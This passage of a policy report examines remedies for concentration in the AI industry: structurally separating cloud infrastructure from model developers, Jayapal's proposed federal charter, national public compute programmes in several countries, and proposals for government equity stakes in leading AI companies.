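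| Data and models | Equal access; joint training that leaves each company's data where it is; a common programming interface |
| Applications | Mostly indirect help, through fair access to the other layers |

Limits on foreign ownership are also common in utility law. For example, foreigners may hold no more than a quarter of the votes in an American airline. Narechania and Sitaraman do not propose such a limit for AI.

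Structural separation is relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether a cloud company owns a model developer. A duty to give all developers equal access needs constant supervision. For example, a cloud company with 100,000 new chips might have orders for 60,000 from its own laboratory, 60,000 from one rival and 30,000 from another. Filling two-thirds of each order seems fair, but all three could learn to order twice what they need to get a larger share.

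Charging a cloud company's own AI laboratory the same price as its rivals does not remove the laboratory's advantage either. Suppose an hour on a chip costs the cloud company $2 and the public price is $3. A rival spends $3. The laboratory also pays $3, but the money stays within the company, which spends only $2 overall. Separating the laboratory from the cloud company removes this advantage, but an independent cloud company could still serve one developer exclusively. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want equal-access duties for dominant cloud companies even after a split.

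They would extend these duties to the models that other companies build on. Brookings cites research that closed models account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper. It attributes this to the cost of moving an application from one model to another. A duty to serve would stop a developer from cutting off an application that competes with its own. The duty would need an exception for models too dangerous to sell widely, but a developer might use that exception against competitors.

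### Jayapal's charter

*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 1 October 2026) describes the charter as a mix of national bank regulation and the federal testing of nuclear materials. The government would shut down companies that refused or broke its terms.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. Smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, and all would have to renew their charters every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. The framework would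 also forbid shared directors, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles.

Each board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. On a board of nine, these three could not outvote the others, but they would see the company's papers and could question its executives. The executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

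Jayapal says in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that privacy, child safety, workers' rights and market concentration are connected problems that stem from market structure and surveillance-based profits. Her office adds that separate bills on each have let lobbyists divide the companies' critics. A single law would bring the critics together, but it would also unite the opponents of each part.

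The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether it would cover Anysphere, which is worth far more than $1 billion but built its main model on someone else's, or DoorDash, which uses AI models to run a delivery business. If 200 companies worth over $1 billion needed a charter, Congress would have to vote on all of them at the start and then on an average of 20 renewals a year. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* argues that AI needs an expert federal agency, as railways and atomic power did. Under Jayapal's plan, the new agency would approve only the small companies, and politicians would decide on the most powerful ones.

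Today an official, the Comptroller of the Currency, charters national banks, and the charters do not expire. A closer precedent for AI charters that come up for renewal is the Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered twice, for 20 years each time. Congress refused to renew the first charter in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second in 1832. An AI company that faced a renewal vote every ten years would have good reason to please whoever was in power.

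### Who would have to sell what?

On 1 December 2026, Rep. Jayapal confirmed that, under her proposed split, Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, would presumably keep the cloud, since keeping the models would also mean leaving retail. It would then have to sell its Nova models and its shares in Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon could keep reselling Claude through Bedrock.

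Microsoft would similarly have to choose between its Azure cloud and its own models, and could not keep both Azure and its stake in OpenAI. It could perhaps run the assistant in its office software on models bought from other companies, unless the assistant itself counted as an AI system.

Google would have the most to separate, because its business covers every layer from chips to search. Gemini's developers would have to form an independent company and rent computing power. Jayapal's office does not want AI "baked into the core Internet platforms", which suggests that Google might not be allowed to put even another company's model into its search results. Meta and SpaceXAI would also have to give up their models, because both own data centres and social networks.

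OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a split would change little in their daily work. But Anthropic plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and the framework would stop it from owning any. A developer that can build its own data centre has an alternative if a cloud company overcharges it. The split would remove that alternative, which is one more reason to combine it with an equal-access duty.

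None of these sales would add a developer to the market. If Amazon sold Nova and Google spun off Gemini, customers would have the same number of models to choose from, and concentration among developers would be unchanged.

### Banks, railways and telephones

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made American banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities (helping companies sell shares and bonds). J.P. Morgan kept the deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed much of the split in 1999. Supporters credit the law with decades of stable banking. It is hard to tell how much the split contributed, because the same law also created federal deposit insurance, which discouraged bank runs.

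The conflict of interest that led Congress to separate commercial and investment banking in 1933 may have been smaller than Congress believed. The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found in 1994 that securities underwritten by commercial banks' affiliates before the split defaulted less often than similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks.

A cloud company that competes with its customers has a conflict of interest too. But it holds no deposits to gamble with, and the split would not protect it if a developer collapsed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still depend on the money Anthropic has promised them for compute, even if they no longer owned its shares.

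Railways are a closer comparison for cloud companies. The Hepburn Act of 1906 was meant to stop railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that a railway with coal mines could not favour its own coal. But in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not count as such a stake. The Court did not order the Reading railway group to separate from its coal business until 1920. Even a simple rule can take years to enforce if lawyers can dispute what ownership means, and AI partnerships leave much room for such disputes because they involve licences, credits and promised purchases.

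In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone networks to settle an antitrust case the government had brought ten years earlier. The local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, and long-distance prices fell steeply, partly because regulators cut the fees carriers paid. Many customers paid more for local service, though. Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor with money from the telephone monopoly, gradually lost much of its basic research.

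Britain's railways illustrate the risk of separating layers of an industry that have to work closely together. The government separated the tracks from the trains in the 1990s, the track company went into administration in 2001, and the government now plans to reunite the two.

Like these utilities, clouds have enormous upfront costs and are difficult to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman report that some businesses told researchers even a 20 per cent discount would not make them switch. But a coal mine often had only one railway, while Anthropic rents from three competing clouds. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for equal access and easier switching than for a forced sale.

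### What could a split cost?

Companies that make both chips and models can design each to suit the other. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that integration may bring real benefits at the bottom of the industry, so they would not separate chips from clouds for now. Splitting clouds from models would raise costs more directly. Narechania and Sitaraman put cloud companies' profit margins at around 30 per cent, which means computing that costs $70 to provide sells for $100. An independent Gemini company would therefore pay about 43 per cent more for computing than Google does now, and would probably pass some of the increase on to customers.

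Separate companies can also work together on design under contract, as Anthropic and Amazon do on Amazon's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent their computing, ranked ahead of Google in late November 2026, so developers evidently do not need to own a cloud to reach the frontier. But the same ranking weakens the case for a split, because the cloud companies' power has not stopped their customers from overtaking them.

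Cloud companies have also paid for much of this progress by investing in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers could probably find other investors now that they have large revenues. A new developer with no revenue would find this much harder, and it would lose the investors who can supply scarce chips. A total ban on cross-shareholdings could therefore protect today's leaders. Allowing small stakes without votes or access to confidential information would reduce that danger.

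Critics also say that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Narechania and Sitaraman reply with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators know too little about a technology when it is new and face companies that are too powerful once it is familiar. They add that the industry's structure changes more slowly than the technology. This is truer of chips and cloud services than of models, whose ranking can change within weeks. But infrastructure ownership can also shift quickly. SpaceXAI went from being a newcomer to renting infrastructure to Anthropic in about two years. A rule that applied only to named companies would soon have been out of date.

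A split could also help foreign rivals. Alibaba has a cloud, a retail business and the Qwen models, and it could keep all three in China. Jayapal's charter would apply to companies doing business in the United States, but it is unclear whether Alibaba would need one. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing. If the split made American models more expensive, more companies might follow Airbnb. But Moonshot AI and Z.ai became leading Chinese developers without owning a large cloud, although Alibaba has invested in Moonshot.

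### Where the proposal stands in Congress

Jayapal had not introduced her framework as a bill by late November 2026. In 2021 she introduced the bipartisan Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a hearing. If President Trump vetoed the charter, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The charter would also compete with dozens of AI bills that members had already introduced by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Ideas under discussion range from a ban on superintelligence to self-regulation on the model of banks (Dayen, 2026,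 *Organized Money*).

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has taken a narrower approach. His office's *A Framework for America’s AI Future*, a July 2026 package, includes a bill on access and "nondiscriminatory transfer" for AI agents. A duty of equal access would probably meet less resistance than a split, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google could keep both their clouds and their models.

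## Do national compute programmes reduce concentration?

A government that cannot split up the AI companies, or prefers not to, can still pay for its own computing power. A national compute programme gives domestic researchers, companies or public agencies time on AI chips that the state has bought, rented or received as a gift. Such programmes take nothing from Google or Amazon, so they meet much less resistance than a charter or a forced sale.

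### Who pays, who owns the machines and who gets time?

Britain pays for supercomputers that universities run. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and a smaller machine, Dawn, at Cambridge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants a similar arrangement for its next supercomputer. Under its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a British research organisation would provide the site and run the service, and DSIT would decide who could use the machine.

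The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), relies heavily on gifts. The National Science Foundation (NSF) combines federal supercomputers with computing, data and models from more than 25 private partners. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot describe the private contributions as "voluntary in-kind contributions". A donor can stop giving at any time. A gift may also cost the donor much less than the list price if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

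India rents chips from private cloud companies and pays up to 40 per cent of each user's bill, which brings the average price below a dollar per chip-hour. A Canadian fund repays small and medium-sized companies up to two-thirds of what they spend on AI computing from Canadian clouds and up to half of what they spend on AI computing from foreign ones.

The EU owns part of its existing supercomputers but will be only a customer of its planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that private consortia would build and operate. According to *FAQs AI Gigafactories* by EuroHPC JU, the public body that buys Europe's supercomputers, the EU and the host country can promise to buy computing time for about five years. Together they would cover up to a third of the cost of the computing equipment. The promise helps a consortium borrow because it guarantees some revenue before the consortium has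 found a private customer. Taxpayers pay only for the hours the consortium delivers, but they own no equipment when the contract ends.

Public programmes limit the free computing time they give companies. Under the British government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, small and medium-sized companies can get up to 20,000 chip-hours, worth $60,000 at a commercial price of $3 an hour. They must use the time within three months, on a product that is not yet on the market. In the EU, small companies also get free time for innovation, while larger ones pay, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Users promise to acknowledge the help in their publications and to submit a report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

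### Four aims that need different machines

Politicians often defend these programmes in the name of "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build, run and control AI without another country's permission. The phrase covers at least four aims.

Research access is the cheapest goal for a national compute programme. A university group testing whether an open-weight model has hidden dangerous abilities may need a few dozen chips for a week. A programme achieves this goal if it serves many such groups and they answer questions that companies neglect.

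Free computing time lets a start-up test an idea before it has investors. But AIRR offers companies free time only for work before a product's launch, so a company that succeeds has to move to a commercial cloud, and most of those are American. The programme may therefore increase competition with OpenAI in applications while also bringing new customers to cloud providers such as Amazon.

Secure government use needs a different kind of service from research. A tax office, for example, needs a model that answers thousands of requests an hour, every working day, on computers that outsiders cannot access. A research machine that makes users queue and shuts down for maintenance would be a poor choice, even if it were fast.

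Training a national frontier model would take most of a supercomputer for months, leaving little for other users. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A single project that used them all for 90 days would use 11.8 million chip-hours (5,448 × 24 × 90), enough to give 588 start-ups the full 20,000 hours each. If a minister promises all four aims from one supercomputer, those aims will compete for the same hours.

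### The main programmes in late 2026

| Programme | Budget | Chips or power | Main users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NAIRR | $35 million for coordination and $100 million for regional hubs, plus donations | About 5,000 H100 equivalents at the start of the pilot | Researchers and students | Pilot since 2024, now becoming permanent |
| Britain: AIRR | Up to £2 billion for all public compute until 2030 | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel chips; a 20–30 megawatt system to follow | Researchers, small companies, public bodies | Open since July 2025 |
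| EU: AI factories | About €10 billion, including supercomputers, 2021–27 | 30,324 chips in January 2026, with 27,104 more on the way | Researchers and small companies; others pay | 19 sites chosen, many still without their own new machine |
| EU: gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public; €20 billion private hoped for | At least 600,000 H100 equivalents at seven sites | Companies, researchers, public bodies | Bidding |
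| India: IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years | More than 38,000 chips in private clouds | Start-ups, researchers, model developers | Open; first large models in February 2026 |
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion | C$705 million for a new supercomputer | Researchers and companies | Grants under way; supercomputer still to come |
| South Korea: government AI chips | ₩1.46 trillion (about $1 billion) in 2025 | 13,136 Nvidia chips | National model teams, universities, start-ups | Domestic clouds operate the chips |

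The American sums are small for a country that has most of the world's AI compute. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations centre. None of it is for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a programme that would give ten regional hubs an average of $10 million each.

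Europe's plans are much larger, but most of the money is still uncertain. The EU intends to combine €10 billion of public money with €20 billion from private investors, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). It has secured only about €1 billion of its share and expects member states to match that, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026). Firm public money therefore amounts to about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the planned total. The rest depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028 and has yet to be agreed by governments.

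The deadline for the three largest sites was 3 December 2026. The EU moved the deadline for the four medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit their money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The winners would have 18 months to start operating.

### How do they compare with one private site?

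Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. China's Horinger site has 81,000 H100 equivalents, which is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million.

| Public capacity | Size | Share of Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR at the start of the pilot | 5,000 H100 equivalents | 0.4% |
| AIRR now | At most 6,500 | 0.6% |
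| Canada's planned supercomputer | Perhaps 10–15 megawatts | 1–2% |
| JUPITER, the EU's fastest AI machine | 24,000 | 2% |
| South Korea's 2025 purchase | About 28,000 | 2% |
| Britain's next system, in 2029–30 | 20–30 megawatts | 2–3% |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 | 3% |
| One large gigafactory at full size | 100,000 | 9% |
| All seven gigafactories at full size | 600,000 | 52% |

The American figure comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The figures for JUPITER and the gigafactories come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The British and Indian figures are calculated as if every chip were an H100, which probably makes them too high. The Canadian figure is based on the assumption that Canada will get as much power for its money as Britain expects from its £750 million system. Power also understates what future machines will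 do, because each generation of chips does more work per megawatt.

Colossus 2 will not still be the largest site when the gigafactories open. The size of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would be eight times as large by September 2028, around when the first gigafactories should start. A large gigafactory can open with 40,000 H100 equivalents, which is 3.5 per cent of Colossus 2 now but would be only 0.4 per cent of a site eight times its size. Electricity shortages may slow the private companies, but they could also delay the gigafactories.

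Even at full size, the seven gigafactories would add only about 3 per cent to the compute that existed worldwide at the end of 2025, so they would barely change the ownership shares economists use to measure concentration. Any larger effect would have to come from how people use the machines.

### What a small fraction can do

A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text:

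6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour, so the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. The table uses the same method for other tasks. The estimate for the test questions is based on 2,000 tokens per answer and a chip running at a tenth of its peak speed, because chips are less efficient at generating answers. The frontier run is one that would occupy all of Colossus 2 for 90 days.

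| Task | H100-hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a 70-billion-weight model on 100,000 questions | About 80 | 1 minute |
| Fine-tune that model on 1 billion tokens | About 290 | 3 minutes |
| Train a 7-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens | 58,000 | 11 hours |
| Train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | 33 days |
| Frontier run | 2.5 billion | 52 years |

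These times assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips, but in practice chips fail or sit idle while others finish. Apertus, a Swiss public model the same size as the fourth example, took about 6 million chip-hours on a national supercomputer.

Public machines are therefore large enough for nearly all academic evaluation and fine-tuning, and for training mid-sized models if one project gets priority. But more chips will not give public researchers access to the most capable models. They cannot run Claude or GPT on Isambard-AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights private. To study these models, they need an agreement with the developer or credits for its API.

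A full gigafactory would come closer to the frontier. In 90 days, 100,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, 30 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The best Chinese developers trail their American rivals by only months with far less compute, so a good European team might build a model not far behind the leaders on such a site. The team would also need chips for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It would have to keep the machine for years, but the EU wants to sell time on it to many customers.

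### What have the programmes produced?

Switzerland released its Apertus model in September 2025, with its weights, training code and details of its data. In February 2026 the Indian company Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on subsidised chips. Neither country has a frontier model, but both have models that work in languages foreign developers tend to neglect, as well as engineers who have now done a large training run. Those engineers are useful even to a government that mostly buys American models, because they can judge what it is buying.

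Most programmes report how many projects they have supported. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 2,334 projects since 2021, though many of them have nothing to do with AI. In Britain, Astronomical AI, a small company, used Isambard-AI to train tools for lung cancer diagnosis. These figures and examples show demand for the machines, but some of the projects might have found computing power elsewhere. A programme could get better evidence of its effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed out.

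Small users can get permission quickly. LUMI, which runs a supercomputer in Finland, promises access within two working days for beginners and approval within four for projects of up to 50,000 chip-hours. Once approved, users may still have to wait for chips to become available.

New public computing capacity arrives slowly. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers had the same number of chips as in July 2025. The government had announced a £36 million upgrade to make Dawn's Cambridge facility six times as powerful, with deployment to begin in the spring, according to techUK's *UK AI innovation boost as government invests £36m* (2026). In the EU, ten of the 19 AI factories were still waiting for new machines in January 2026, and six were temporarily offering older ones.

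Public supercomputers can also concentrate capability within a country. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, reports that Oxford, Cambridge and three London universities accounted for 82 per cent of early AIRR use. Many of Britain's AI researchers work at these five universities, so the figure does not prove that the selection was unfair. But researchers elsewhere may need technical help as well as free computing time, since someone who has never used a supercomputer can waste most of their allotted time learning how.

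Idle capacity is harder to measure. Undated slides from the NAIRR Pilot put use of partner resources at 80 per cent, when the programme had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Donated resources can go unused while applicants wait if a company gives cloud credits but researchers need something else. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported a worse case in March 2025: up to 80 per cent of China's newly built AI computing capacity stood unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build data centres, many in remote places or without the right equipment for customers' needs.

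### Whose sovereignty?

The EuroHPC JU tender for the gigafactories defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep autonomous control of each site. A European company must lead the consortium, the data must stay in the EU, and the site must be protected from interference under foreign laws.

However, the chips will mostly be American. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, states that a consortium using American processors must comply with any US restrictions on their use. A site can therefore refuse an American court's demand for data and still have to follow American rules about which customers may use its chips.

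Owning foreign chips is still safer than renting a foreign model. A rented model can disappear overnight, as Anthropic's newest ones did in June, whereas chips that a country has already installed would normally keep working after an export ban. A data centre that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would lose a fifth of its capacity in the first year of a ban and all of it after five years. The country could look for another supplier during that time, though a lack of software updates or spare parts might leave it less time to do so.

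A gigafactory's effect on concentration also depends on who operates it and who its customers are. According to the same briefing, consortia may bring in "international hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, as major customers that keep operational control over their part of the computing. Such a customer would make a gigafactory much easier to finance. But if Microsoft rented 60 per cent of a European site, the site would mostly expand an American cloud. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, called for a sovereign selection process. Its members would gain from strict rules, but the concern is reasonable.

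Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to buy computing at a new data centre in Canada that the American company CoreWeave would run. Cohere gets chips sooner than it would by building its own site, but its government-funded computing depends on a company subject to US law.

South Korea also applies the sovereignty test to the model itself. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models and planned to eliminate some after each round. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, after finding that Naver's model relied on a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule forces Korean teams to learn every step themselves and to use scarce computing power on parts they could have downloaded for free.

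### Does the money mainly enrich the incumbents?

The American research groups AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued in 2021 that the proposed NAIRR would strengthen the large technology companies, because it was likely to depend on their cloud services. Companies' gifts of chips and software have a similar effect, because students who learn on one company's products will probably ask for them in their first job.

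If half of the €30 billion for Europe's gigafactories were spent on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would receive €15 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is above 70 per cent, so it would make a gross profit of at least €10.5 billion, more than the entire public contribution to the gigafactories.

Supporters can reply that Nvidia sells nearly every advanced chip it can make, so a European order mostly takes chips from another buyer and adds little to Nvidia's profit. That buyer may well be Google or Amazon, in which case the programme moves some capacity away from the dominant cloud providers. This argument holds only until supply catches up with demand.

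The effect on concentration also depends on which incumbents gain. A public supercomputer built with Nvidia chips does not reduce concentration in chips, but it can help a university or a new developer that would otherwise need a deal with a cloud company. Narechania and Sitaraman include a public cloud among their remedies for this reason.

Governments can also use their purchases to help new suppliers. Britain's £750 million budget for its next system includes £150 million reserved for novel chips that run trained models and another £250 million for specialised hardware, according to DSIT. A first large order can help a chip start-up find investors and improve its software. Researchers bear some of the risk, because a new chip may arrive late or run their programs badly. A state that spends the whole budget on Nvidia gets a more useful machine at first but has fewer suppliers to choose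 from later.

### Would pooling help?

The CERN laboratory near Geneva is the usual model for pooling. European governments founded it in 1954 because none could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income and share the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2025 and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That would be about €11 billion a year, roughly 2 per cent of what the five largest American technology companies expected to invest in 2026.

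The gigafactory plan costs about as much but spreads the chips out. EuroHPC JU expects sites in at least seven member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A single site with 600,000 H100 equivalents would have about half the capacity of Colossus 2, but the largest required site will have only 9 per cent. Developers can train one model across several sites, but the chips then lose time waiting for data from each other. Spreading the sites helps politically because each government can show its voters a data centre at home. It also suits research access and start-ups quite well, but it is close to the worst arrangement for a European frontier model.

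Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants middle powers to cooperate more widely, and warned in January 2026 that they might otherwise have to choose between the great powers and the giant cloud companies. Even combined, their current public machines would not be enough for a frontier laboratory. AIRR, JUPITER, the Indian programme and South Korea's 2025 purchase together have fewer than 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 8 per cent of Colossus 2, and training one model on such different chips in four countries would be difficult.

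The middle powers have more to offer as suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. An alliance could offer reliable supplies in return for guaranteed access to chips and frontier models. But Dutch and South Korean companies earn a great deal from American customers, so their governments would be reluctant to threaten to cut off supplies on behalf of Canada or India.

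Publishing results would also be riskier for a joint AI laboratory than it is for CERN, because a frontier model may be able to break into banks' computer systems, whereas physics measurements don't give anyone a weapon. The members would have to agree in advance who holds the weights, which uses they allow and whether one government can veto a release. If they published everything, the United States and China could use the results without paying. If they kept the weights to themselves, members would gain an independent supplier, but countries outside the group would have one more foreign developer that could refuse to serve them.

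## Should the state own part of the leading AI companies?

A government could acquire shares in the leading AI companies instead of building its own AI capability. Shares held by the state or a public fund are called a public equity stake. The US government had already taken stakes in chip, mineral and energy companies by June 2026, when a Republican president and a socialist senator supported extending the idea to AI companies.

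### How the idea spread

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate on 1 June that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. Four days later, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public". Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples of the companies involved, though Hiru News reported that Trump had not named any. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a donation of the company's shares for over a year. Trump's remarks still surprised some AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

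Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, to go into a new public fund. Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5 per cent as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

The other companies have been less forthcoming. Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that the company was "sitting it out". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to fund a basic income, while Elon Musk wants the federal government to send people checks, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Neither idea requires a company to give up shares.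 Google and Meta did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026).

The White House had released no details of its plans as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee with no other sponsor. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's gift may also need Congress to act. Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says an executive order cannot create one (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

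### Money, votes, vetoes and information

A shareholder can make money from dividends or a rise in the share price. Most shares also carry votes on directors and on major decisions such as mergers. A special share, often called a golden share, can instead let its holder veto a few specified decisions. A shareholder may also get unpublished information about the company, usually through a seat on the board. A government can negotiate for any of these without the others.

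| | 5 per cent without votes | 50 per cent with votes | One share with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5 per cent of dividends and gains | Half of dividends and gains | None |
| Votes | None | Half, with board seats to match | None |
| Veto | None | Anything that needs a majority vote | Only the listed decisions |
| Information | Only what the company publishes, unless a contract adds more | Board papers, through its directors | Whatever the agreement provides |

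A small stake suits a government that wants revenue. It would not help a government that is worried about how companies handle dangerous discoveries, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. That government would benefit more from a right to information than from a large block of non-voting shares.

### What would the public receive?

A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). That is about $125 for each of some 342 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each person would get about $6 annually.

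Sanders's fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would be so much larger because it would take half of each company and cover many more companies. The bill applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations.

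It is unclear where the cash for the public's dividend would come from. Paying out 5 per cent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Since the fund would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to all shareholders, more than the five largest US technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, but if the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent after ten years, reducing the public's control over the companies.

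Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the transfer. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the Treasury. An investor with 10 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10 per cent of the company to 5 per cent. A gift of 5 per cent would take about 5.3 new shares and leave the same investor with 9.5 per cent. The company would get no money for the new shares, whereas it would if an ordinary investor bought them.

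The bill would also make later fundraising more expensive, because the company would have to give the Treasury one new share for every share it issued to anyone else. To raise $80 billion, a developer would have to issue shares worth $160 billion and give half to the Treasury. The same rule covers shares paid to employees. It would burden developers that depend on new investors and share-based pay more than a company that can finance its data centres from profits.

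### How Sanders would use the votes

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, in charge of the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and House, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would appoint directors to each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue these directors for acting against the company's financial interests.

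With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, some shareholders never vote. If a fifth of the other half stayed away, the fund would win by 50 votes to 40. The commission could therefore control these companies, although Sanders's office emphasises the commission's power to block harmful decisions.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI operations from their other businesses within 90 days. Google would have to separate Gemini from its search engine, as under Jayapal's charter, but Gemini could keep its AI data centres because the bill treats both as AI businesses. The deadline is hardly realistic, given that AT&T had two years to break up in the 1980s.

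### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting federal grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, the stake cost about $8.9 billion. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it votes with Intel's board on most matters. The government can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This discourages Intel from selling control of the factories, but it does not let the government veto a sale.

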